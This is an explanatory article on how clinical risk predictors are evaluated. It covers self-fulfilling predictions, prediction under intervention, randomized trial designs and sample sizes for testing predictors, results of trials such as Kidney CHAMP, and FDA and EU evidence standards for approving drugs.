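| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
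| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this table as a way to look for past harm from a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

They also prove that if a model was well calibrated on past patients and stays so after doctors start acting on it, the change in the equation must be zero for every group. Doctors then either treat the same patients as before or change treatment only where it makes no difference.

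In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have shown that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survived. But staff might attribute the gap to sicker patients and update the model to predict 30%. The updated model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and its predictions would appear to justify leaving those patients untreated.

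*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that doctors use to decide who should receive extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO when the prediction is below 10%, so the patient does not get it and dies. When developers retrain the model on such patients, its prediction for them falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but developers cannot tell from the data whether these patients would now survive, because none of them receive it.

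### When success looks like failure

A predictor can also look less accurate because it helped doctors prevent the outcome it predicted, and researchers call such a model a "victim of its own success." Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the treatment prevents the drop in some patients. An analyst who later compares the scores with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk.

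The effect on the AUC can be as large as in the radiotherapy example. In another invented example, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure under the old care, which gives an AUC of 0.70. If prompt treatment halves the number of cases in the high-risk group, total cases fall from 50 to 30, but the AUC falls to 0.60 and the model now predicts twice as many cases in that group as occur. A hospital that judged the model on its AUC and this overprediction might switch it off.

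Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such effects could help explain results like the low AUC of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. In principle they could, but the model's success is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Epic's first version also ranked patients less well than its successor when four health systems ran it in the background.

### How far the argument reaches

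Real predictors use many inputs, and doctors usually treat some patients and not others even before they have a score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so their table may not hold for them, but harm is still possible. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of death from pneumonia that was meant to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It rated people with asthma as low risk. They had done well in the past because hospitals often gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if they were sent home.

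The calibration result also has limits. When a predictor uses many inputs, different kinds of patients can have the same score, and gains for some could offset losses for others, leaving calibration intact. A predictor can also help without changing the outcome it predicts. If the kidney tool prompts a doctor to start planning dialysis earlier, the patient may be better prepared even though the chance of kidney failure is the same. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that ordinary models are suitable for care planning and psychological support.

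Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) think the warnings go too far. Replying in *Precision psychiatry* to an article which argued that non-causal prediction models may be "futile at best", they point out that a doctor can reasonably offer extra treatment to high-risk patients if the treatment is known to help on average. This is consistent with the equation as long as the treatment helps every group, because adding it can then only improve the outcome. The danger is mainly in withholding care because a patient's risk is low or their prognosis is hopeless. Using the kidney tool to refer more patients is therefore fairly safe, apart from the burden of unnecessary appointments. Using it to discharge low-risk patients from a specialist clinic would be riskier, since the clinic's care may be the reason their risk is low.

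It is unclear how often harmful self-fulfilling predictions occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found that such cases arose without extreme values, sometimes with the AUC rising by more than 0.1. But the simulations did not involve real patients, so they cannot show how often this happens in practice. Doctors do use predictions to withhold treatment. In small cell lung cancer, for example, prognostic scores have been designed to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. Neither van Amsterdam and colleagues nor Balcarcel and colleagues cite a deployed predictor that demonstrably harmed patients in this way. However, hospitals that monitor only the AUC would not notice such harm, so the lack of cited cases is only weak reassurance.

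The closest real evidence concerns doctors' own predictions. Many patients who are comatose after a cardiac arrest die because doctors withdraw life support, believing they will not recover, and the death then appears to confirm the prognosis. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients at one US centre who had died after withdrawal of life support or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts usually reviewed each case. In 64% of cases, at least one thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital with continued support, which is a low threshold. All the reviewers of a case agreed on at least a 1% chance in 16% of cases, and on at least a 5% chance in about 5%. These are opinions about what might have happened, so they cannot show how many patients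 would have lived.

Studies of patients who kept receiving support give more direct evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw support in the first four weeks. No patient with a good outcome had two or more bad signs, such as absent reflexes and a severely abnormal brain-wave recording, within 14 days. Withdrawal of support therefore probably does not explain most of the link between these signs and poor outcomes. Single early signs were less reliable. Doctors tested eye reflexes in the first week in 29 patients who later had good outcomes, and five of them had no reflexes.

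Other evidence suggests that doctors' pessimism can lead to deaths. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of severe brain injury, cites patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation. According to *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021), survival after brain haemorrhage improved markedly when one centre introduced a standard set of early treatments, apparently because doctors issued fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours. These cases involved no software, but doctors could act on a computer's pessimistic prediction in the same way.

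### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the patient's risk with it and without it. Developers usually cannot get these two numbers by adding treatment to the model's inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues show why with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the drug entry lowers the predicted risk to 8%, as if she would be safer without the drugs. This is probably due to confounding, where something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, and that history, which is not in the model, also raises their risk.

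Leaving out treated or untreated patients does not solve the problem, because doctors chose who received treatment. In a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients, every study included only people who had received ECMO, though the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should get it. Ignoring treatment also causes problems. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, was developed without accounting for patients who started statins during follow-up. A person may have a low score because similar people started statins later, so the score may understate that person's risk without statins. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) is named after this problem.

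Methods for *prediction under intervention* estimate what a patient's risk would be if doctors followed a stated treatment plan. Researchers can apply these methods to ordinary medical records if the records include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if patients of each kind had some chance of receiving each treatment. Researchers cannot prove from the records alone that no such factor is missing.

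*Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method to a predictor of prostate cancer spread. Of 710 men in Turin, 302 had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. The researchers modelled how each month's risks of spread and of death from other causes depended on surgery and on the men's characteristics. They then simulated the same men without surgery and re-estimated the predictor on the simulated data. Its five-year AUC on those data was 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary version, but 11.6% of the men moved into a different risk band. For most of them, predicted risk changed by about five percentage points.

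In the Turin data, surgery was linked to a 61% lower rate of death from causes other than prostate cancer. Removing the prostate is unlikely to have caused this, which suggests that the assumptions did not hold. Zugna and colleagues think that surgeons probably selected healthier men, and that adjusting for age, other illnesses and social deprivation did not fully correct for that selection.

### Estimating the benefit of treatment

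If randomized trials have already measured a drug's effect, researchers can combine that effect with a predicted risk. Jansz, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Precision medicine in type 2 diabetes*, did this for SGLT2 inhibitors in people with type 2 diabetes and little or no kidney disease:

predicted benefit = S^HR − S

A combined analysis of trials put the drug's hazard ratio, the rate of kidney disease progression with the drug divided by the rate without it, at 0.62. For someone with a 1% predicted risk of progression within three years if untreated, the predicted benefit is a reduction in that risk of about 0.4 percentage points. For someone with a 10% risk, it is about 3.7 points.

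Jansz and colleagues compared this method with the guidelines' urine albumin threshold. They estimated that treating the roughly 25,300 people with the largest predicted benefit would prevent 253 cases of progression over three years, compared with 228 if the same number were chosen by the threshold. The gain is modest, and the estimate assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone. The trials designed to measure kidney outcomes had not included people with such healthy kidneys, so Jansz and colleagues compared people starting SGLT2 inhibitors with people starting other diabetes drugs. They found a similar hazard ratio of 0.58, though unmeasured differences between the groups could have affected it. They could check average benefits in groups of patients, but not the benefit predicted for any one person, because nobody can both take the drug and go without it.

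Even a good estimate of benefit does not show how doctors will use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a randomized trial in which only some caregivers have access to the predictor. Researchers then need not measure every confounder, and the result includes the effects of doctors ignoring or misreading the score. A hospital outside the trial that applies the result must assume that its patients, treatments and response to the score are similar enough to those in the trial.

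## Trials that test whether using a predictor helps patients

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign the drug. A risk score affects patients only through people's decisions, so researchers testing the kidney tool must assign access to the score together with a response to it. They can specify more or less of that response in advance, either by showing doctors the score and letting them decide how to respond, or by attaching a programme of care to it.

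Researchers at Yale took the first approach in REVEAL-HF, a trial in adults admitted to hospital with acute heart failure. When clinicians at four centres entered orders, they saw an alert with the patient's estimated risk of death within 12 months, unless the patient was in the control group, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Neither patients' outcomes nor clinicians' decisions differed significantly between the groups, DocWire News reported in 2021. Doctors referred more of the high-risk patients to palliative care whether or not they saw the alert, which suggests that they already had a fair idea of who was likely to die. The researchers concluded that the trial suggests "a limited utility of an information-alone approach", according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. They added that the score might have helped a subset of patients too small for the trial to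 detect. The trial's leader, Tariq Ahmad, acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts.

In the Kidney CHAMP trial, Jhamb, Weltman and colleagues (2024, *Electronic Health Record Population Health Management for Chronic Kidney Disease Care*) took the second approach. They searched the records of 101 primary care practices in western Pennsylvania for patients at high risk of losing kidney function who were not seeing a kidney specialist. Most qualified because the Kidney Failure Risk Equation gave them a five-year risk of at least 4%. In about half of the practices, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's care and sent recommendations to the family doctor shortly before an appointment, and nurses taught patients about the disease. The other practices provided their usual care. Risk scores helped select the patients in both groups, so the trial tested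 whether this extra support helps high-risk patients, but could not show whether the equation selects better candidates for it than doctors would.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) advise researchers to record how the tool changed diagnoses and treatments as well as what happened to patients. Otherwise, if a trial finds no benefit, readers won't know whether doctors ignored the score or acted on it without helping patients.

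### Small live studies

After a silent trial, researchers usually agree on when they would switch the tool off, then let a few clinicians in one ward or clinic see its output. DECIDE-AI (2022) is the reporting guideline for this stage. As Fosset and colleagues summarize it, researchers should document how the tool fits into the clinic's routine, how clinicians interact with it, and each change to the tool during the study.

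These studies are good at exposing practical faults. Google Health's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on stored images before the company tried it in 11 Thai clinics. Genin and Grote report that the software rejected more than a fifth of the new images, many of them taken in poor light, and clinics asked those patients to come back another day. Slow internet connections also caused delays. A predictor that needs a recent urine test could have similar problems.

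A small live study cannot show benefit without a fair comparison. Many hospitals compare outcomes before and after installing a tool, but other things may change at the same time. For example, a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may also train its nurses to recognize sepsis. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) identify this weakness in most earlier studies of early warning scores.

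Large studies can have the same problem. Researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals with TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, and found that patients got treatment sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transforming sepsis management* that the study had no group without TREWS. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed wards or in patients with obvious infections, and those patients might have done better anyway.

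### Randomizing patients, doctors or hospitals

The simplest design randomizes individual patients. The software calculates a score for every patient, but clinicians see scores only for those randomly assigned to the tool group. This design needs the fewest patients and can work in a single hospital. Its typical failure is contamination, in which clinicians apply what they learn from the tool to control patients. A doctor who has seen twenty high scores from the kidney tool may notice that most of those patients had a lot of albumin in their urine, and may start to refer similar patients in the control group. The two groups then receive more similar care, which can make a useful tool appear to have no effect.

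Researchers can instead randomly assign doctors, so that each one always or never sees the scores. But trials tend to have many patients and few doctors. Genin and Grote looked at seven early trials of medical AI, five of which had four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, one group will always have more seniors, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it will have all three. This imbalance matters because experience can change how useful a tool is. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote cite, inexperienced doctors gained a lot from AI advice. Experienced doctors gained little, and when they abandoned a confident diagnosis because of the advice, they tended to end up with a wrong one.

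Genin and Grote prefer to allocate patients to doctors first and then randomize each doctor-patient pair, so that every doctor works both with and without the tool. This removes differences between doctors from the comparison but brings back contamination. The design therefore suits a tool that gives doctors a new number for each patient better than one that changes their habits.

In a cluster randomized trial, researchers assign whole practices, wards or hospitals. Jhamb and colleagues chose this design to limit contamination, and it also suits programmes that involve an organization's staff as a team. One weakness is that clusters differ. In Kidney CHAMP, 8.9% of patients in the intervention practices lived in small towns or rural areas, compared with 2.6% of control patients. Another weakness is that staff know their practice's assignment before they enrol anyone, so they may enrol different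 kinds of patients. Jhamb and colleagues reduced this risk by searching electronic records for patients and enrolling them unless they or their doctors opted out.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and switches over at a time chosen by lot. With three hospitals and four quarters, the schedule might look like this:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
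| Hospital A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

When hospitals start using a predictor at different times, researchers can compare each hospital with its own earlier results and with hospitals that have not yet started. This design suits a health system that plans to give every site the tool but cannot train all staff at once. Bonnici and colleagues planned to use it for an electronic early warning score. *Minimisation of dialysis risk in hospital patients with chronic kidney disease (MinDial)* (Stelzer, Binder and colleagues, 2024) describes a German kidney trial with the same design. Fosset and colleagues cite a completed trial in cancer care, in which doctors received machine-learning predictions of death along with prompts to act on them, and had more conversations with high-risk patients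 about the goals of their care.

Changes over time that are unrelated to the tool are the usual source of error in a stepped-wedge trial. Most of the data without the tool come from early in the year and most of the data with it from late in the year, so the analysis must separate the tool's effect from any general trend, which works only if the trend is similar at every site. The design also suits slow outcomes poorly, because a patient may be treated both without and with the tool before the outcome occurs. For example, a patient who enters Hospital C in January spends nine months without the kidney tool and most of the next five years with it.

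An adaptive platform trial tests several interventions under one master protocol. Researchers analyse the results at planned intervals and can then drop a failing intervention, add a new one, or assign more patients to whichever is doing best. Fosset and colleagues propose treating each new version of a predictor as another intervention. In their hypothetical sepsis example, if an interim analysis suggests that the predictor is harming one group of patients, that group returns to standard care while developers retrain it, and the trial continues for everyone else.

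Frequent analyses raise the risk of false positives. If researchers check five times and declare success whenever the result is significant at the 5% level, a useless tool will pass about 14% of the time. They must therefore set a stricter standard at each check. They must also avoid comparing patients on a new version of the tool with control patients from a year earlier. For a predictor of kidney failure, recruitment could end before there are enough five-year results to adapt the trial to.

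In all of these designs, clinicians know whether they are using the tool. Doctors in the control group may work harder because they know that researchers are comparing them with a machine, which methodologists call the John Henry effect. The developers of one colonoscopy aid tried to prevent this by giving the control group a sham system that put alerts on bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compared assisted doctors with distracted ones, which would exaggerate the benefit. A sham kidney score would be worse, since doctors might refer patients based on it. Researchers can still hide the group assignments from the people who judge the outcomes, and they can run the trial for more than a few weeks so that the novelty wears off.

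### How many patients a trial needs

To compare death rates with and without a tool, researchers can calculate the number of patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736)/0.0004, or about 3,200 patients per group.

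Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient from one hospital provides less new information than a patient from another. In a cluster trial, researchers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With clusters of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The trial now needs about 6,340 patients, or 127 clusters, per group. Recruiting more patients at each site helps only up to a point, because at this correlation one hospital never provides more information than 50 unrelated patients would.

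A trial that randomizes clusters may still need fewer patients than one that randomizes individual patients and accepts contamination. If doctors carry half of the benefit over to control patients, the individually randomized trial would compare death rates of 9% and 8% and need about 12,200 patients per group.

A trial with a five-year progression outcome would need even more patients, because kidney failure is rare. Stewart and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of patients with a score in Greater Manchester reached dialysis or a transplant. At that rate, a trial that enrolled everyone with a score would need about 45,000 patients per group to detect a fall of one-fifth. Restricting it to patients above the 5% referral threshold, 7% of whom reached dialysis or a transplant, would cut this to about 4,700 per group. The two groups together would still need more than three times as many people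 as were above the threshold in Greater Manchester. If a fifth of participants dropped out, as Jhamb and colleagues assumed in their planning, the trial would have to recruit about 5,900 per group.

Researchers can record more events in less time by counting an earlier sign of kidney damage. Kidney CHAMP counted a 40% fall in estimated filtration rate as well as kidney failure, and an estimated 10.9% of control patients had one or the other within two years. However, some patients whose filtration falls by 40% will never need dialysis, so preventing the fall matters less to them.

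Deaths also complicate a long trial more than a short one. In Kidney CHAMP, an estimated 17–19% of patients died within two years, so a programme that kept frail patients alive longer could appear to cause more kidney failure. Jhamb and colleagues treated death as a competing event. They treated choosing medical care without dialysis the same way, because the programme's education sessions might have led patients to that choice.

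### What randomized trials have found

Predictors of deterioration on hospital wards have one of the longest trial records. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) reports that 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one. The alerts identified patients in danger, but when the system notified a nurse, flagged patients died or went to intensive care as often as those in the control group.

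In a later trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, alerts went directly to a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. According to *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, 17.8% of patients in the alert group and 18.2% of those in the control group were transferred to intensive care. The trial had 571 patients, so it could reliably have detected only a large effect, roughly a fall from 18% to 10%.

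*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies that compared AI tools in live use with ordinary care, six of them randomized. In one of the non-randomized studies, on ward deterioration, nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores from 19 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet adopted the system. However, the hospitals did not adopt it in random order, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

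A randomized project at one US emergency department also assigned a specific professional to respond. When the software flagged possible sepsis, it automatically notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients, those in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Taj and colleagues conclude that who receives an alert, and what that person does about it, may matter as much as the model's accuracy. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the studies tested different tools in different patients.

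The best evidence that a predictor can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan, published in 2024. Software analyzed the electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be about 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Taj and colleagues note that the benefit was concentrated in patients the software rated as high risk, which makes the finding more credible because those were the patients whose doctors received alerts.

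A 2025 trial of a related tool found no such benefit. The software looked for a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of patients in the intervention group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days. The hazard ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). A relative reduction as large as the 2024 trial's would be at the very edge of that range. Almost identical shares of patients had an echocardiogram, the heart scan that would confirm the problem (17.1% and 17.3%), and doctors have little opportunity to improve survival if an alert doesn't lead them to order more scans.

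Kidney CHAMP is the most relevant trial for the kidney tool, and it found no clear benefit. Over a median of 17 months, 57 of 754 patients in the intervention practices (7.6%) lost at least 40% of their filtration rate or reached kidney failure, compared with 72 of 842 in the control practices (8.6%). After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.38). More than 97% of patients in the intervention group received the specialist and pharmacist reviews, so poor delivery does not explain the result. They also spent more time on ACE inhibitors or related drugs, which protect the kidneys, but only by 34 days a year (197 compared with 163).

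Jhamb and colleagues optimistically chose a sample size to detect a hazard ratio of 0.64, close to the 0.62 for SGLT2 inhibitors in the combined drug trials that Jansz and colleagues used. Their programme would have had to help the average patient about as much as one of the best available drugs helps the people who take it. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a reduction of 10% or 20% is still possible.

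A null result can look positive if researchers analyse only the patients who followed the plan. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial, with 23,745 participants, of a tool that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Practices in the intervention group invited high-risk patients for testing. Among all high-risk patients, doctors diagnosed this or a related rhythm disorder in 5.63% of the intervention group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among those who had the tests, the figure was 9.41%. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, so comparing only those who accepted with the entire control group loses the benefit of random assignment.

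Taj and colleagues found that tools consistently improved the process of care across their nine studies, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them, the 2024 electrocardiogram trial, was randomized.

### The case against conventional trials

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomized trials are "ill-suited" to clinical AI because they are slow, their results may not apply elsewhere, and the software changes over time. They still accept random assignment, and favour stepped-wedge designs, platform designs, and pragmatic trials, which enrol ordinary patients in routine care. They agree that a new or high-risk model needs a trial before hospitals adopt it.

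A trial often takes several years from design to publication. How much this delay matters depends on the outcome and the tool. Deaths from sepsis occur within weeks, and the 2024 electrocardiogram trial needed only 90 days of follow-up per patient. Researchers can also save time by taking outcomes from routine records, as Jhamb and colleagues did, with data missing for only 2.5% of patients at the end of the study. A trial that follows patients for five years to measure kidney failure is much more likely to last longer than the software stays in use. But some predictors change slowly. NICE adopted the Kidney Failure Risk Equation more than a decade after the period covered by its original validation, which left ample time for a trial.

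Fosset and colleagues also warn that medicine may change while a trial is running. When doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis in 2016, models trained on the old one began to perform erratically. They say a trial that spanned such a change would face "catastrophic confounding". This is too strong for a trial whose groups run side by side, because the new definition applies to both at once. The result may be harder to interpret, but the comparison is still fair, especially if the outcome is death, which does not depend on how doctors define sepsis. Such a change would confound a before-and-after study.

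The same answer applies to another of their objections, performative prediction. A randomized trial is meant to measure the effect of any change in treatment that the score causes, and patients treated without the score show what would have happened otherwise.

The concern that a trial's results may not hold elsewhere is harder to dismiss. Fosset and colleagues cite research on antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia, in which models that predicted well in one setting did little better than chance in another. Results from a teaching hospital with plenty of nurses may likewise be a poor guide to a small hospital where nobody is free to answer an alert. Trials at many different sites can show how much the effect varies.

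Researchers can also adjust a trial's result for a new population, a method called transportability analysis. For example, suppose an alert prevents four deaths per 100 high-risk patients and none among other patients. If half of the trial's patients were high-risk, the alert prevented an average of two deaths per 100 patients. At a hospital where only a fifth are high-risk, researchers would expect it to prevent 0.8 deaths per 100. This method works only if the researchers measured whatever makes the effect larger or smaller, and if the trial included patients and working conditions like those at the new hospital.

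### When the software changes during a trial

A predictor may need an update partway through a trial, perhaps because it has started to overestimate risk for older patients. Forbidding updates keeps the analysis simple but may leave patients with a tool its makers know is faulty. Testing each update as a separate option, as in a platform trial, soon becomes impractical. If the old version lowers mortality to 8% and a recalibrated version lowers it to 7.8%, a trial would need more than 280,000 patients per group to detect the difference.

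The alternative is to decide beforehand how the analysis will treat a model update. A trial's estimand is the exact effect it sets out to measure. Its definition specifies the patients, the treatments compared, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of intercurrent events, which are events after the trial starts that affect what the results mean. Fosset and colleagues treat a model update as an intercurrent event, and international guidance on trial statistics offers several ways to handle such events.

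Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers count every patient's outcome, even if the tool is updated during the trial. Suppose the death rate in the control group is 10% all year, while the rate with the tool is 9.5% under version 1.0 and 8% after an update in July. If equal numbers of patients enter in each half of the year, the average death rate with the tool is 8.75%, a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. This is the benefit of the tool as its makers maintained it during the trial, which is probably what a hospital that will receive regular updates wants to know.

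Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened without the update. In the same example, the estimate is 0.5 points, assuming version 1.0 would have worked as well in the second half of the year as in the first. The control group simplifies this calculation because it shows whether the death rate was changing for other reasons. However, each half-year has only half the patients, so the estimates are less precise.

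Fosset and colleagues describe a harder case, in which researchers want to compare uninterrupted use of version 1.0 with the sequence of versions that patients actually had. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the update with other changes over time. They suggest the parametric g-formula, in which analysts model how patients' conditions and outcomes develop, then simulate the same patients under each sequence. The accuracy of the result depends on those models. The method also compares only the versions with each other, so it does not show whether either is better than no tool.

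Two guidelines from 2020 require researchers to put such plans and changes in writing. Under SPIRIT-AI, the protocol should name the model's version and explain the procedure for updating it, the role of human oversight and how data will be handled. Under CONSORT-AI, the final report should describe how clinicians received and used the output, what happened when data were missing or of poor quality, and any updates during the trial. According to Genin and Grote, both guidelines also call for details of the model's design and training and of cases where it failed or misled clinicians, and both encourage researchers to publish the code.

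The guidelines let researchers choose their methods, including whether to randomize patients or doctors and how to balance experienced and inexperienced doctors between the groups. Of the early trials that Genin and Grote reviewed, only one compared the expertise of the clinicians in the two groups, and its follow-up trial omitted that comparison.

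## What a medicine must show before it is sold

A trial like Kidney CHAMP is usually optional for the maker of a predictor, but the maker of a new medicine normally has to run one.

### From the laboratory to the regulator

Development begins with laboratory and animal studies of what a compound does in the body and at what dose it becomes toxic. In the United States, the company then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application containing the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial in people. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The agency wants this stage to go faster. According to its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial needs.

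Trials in people usually run in three phases:

| Phase | Main purpose | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check safety and find doses people can tolerate | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers |
| 2 | Look for signs of benefit in patients and choose a dose | Up to several hundred |
| 3 | Compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment, and record less common harms | About 300 to 3,000 |

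An approval rests mainly on what regulators call pivotal trials, most of which are in phase 3. One such trial, DAPA-CKD, tested the SGLT2 inhibitor dapagliflozin in kidney disease. Researchers randomly assigned 4,304 patients, more than twice as many as in Kidney CHAMP, to the drug or a placebo. Over a median of 2.4 years, 9.2% of the drug group and 14.5% of the placebo group lost half their kidney function, reached kidney failure, or died of kidney or cardiovascular disease.

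The company then submits its evidence for review. FDA reviewers decide whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, so they can still reject a drug that works. Safety monitoring continues after approval.

### The legal standard

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statute's definition: "evidence consisting of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts must be able to conclude from this evidence that the drug has the effect its label claims.

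Like IMDRF's clinical validation, this standard depends on what the maker claims. But the FDA also requires the effect to be clinically meaningful, so a company that claimed only to lower a protein in the blood would have to explain why that matters to patients.

An adequate and well-controlled investigation must separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. FDA regulations therefore cover the choice of comparison group, how patients enter it, protection against bias, the measurement of outcomes and the analysis. The comparison group can receive a placebo, a different dose, another treatment or no treatment. It can also consist of past patients, so the law does not strictly require randomization. Even a randomized trial can be disqualified if it is poorly run, for instance if many patients drop out and their missing results could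 bias the comparison.

European Union law similarly requires regulators to refuse a medicine if its maker has not provided enough evidence that it works, or if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. The rules call for controlled trials, randomized where possible, but set no minimum number. Under European Medicines Agency (EMA) guidance, a single pivotal trial has to be exceptionally compelling.

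### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA generally read the US statute as calling for two trials. In 1997 Congress stated that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could also be enough. In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who directed the agency's biologics centre, announced that the FDA would expect this combination by default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and argued that regulators now have other ways to tell whether a drug works, such as its measured effects on its biological target.

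Requiring two trials protects against chance results. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two is 0.025², or about 6 in 10,000. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 do, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. A one-trial rule would let through 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones. A two-trial rule would let through 81 working drugs and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of those passing a single trial would be useless. Prasad and Makary's case for requiring only one trial is therefore strongest for drugs with well-understood biology, which are more likely to work.

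The June 2026 draft guidance takes this into account. The FDA describes two ways to rely on a single trial:

- An ordinary adequate and well-controlled trial can suffice if strong confirmatory evidence supports it, usually from trials in a related disease or of similar drugs.
- If such evidence is lacking, the trial itself must be highly persuasive. It should typically enrol a broad population at several sites, measure something like death or irreversible illness, and lose track of few patients. Early-phase results can then serve as the confirmatory evidence. For a drug with a low prior chance of working, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough.

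The agency may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first left out age groups that will use the drug. It prefers two different trials to two identical ones, because identical trials could share a flaw. The guidance is still a draft, and the final version will not be binding either. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the one-trial policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

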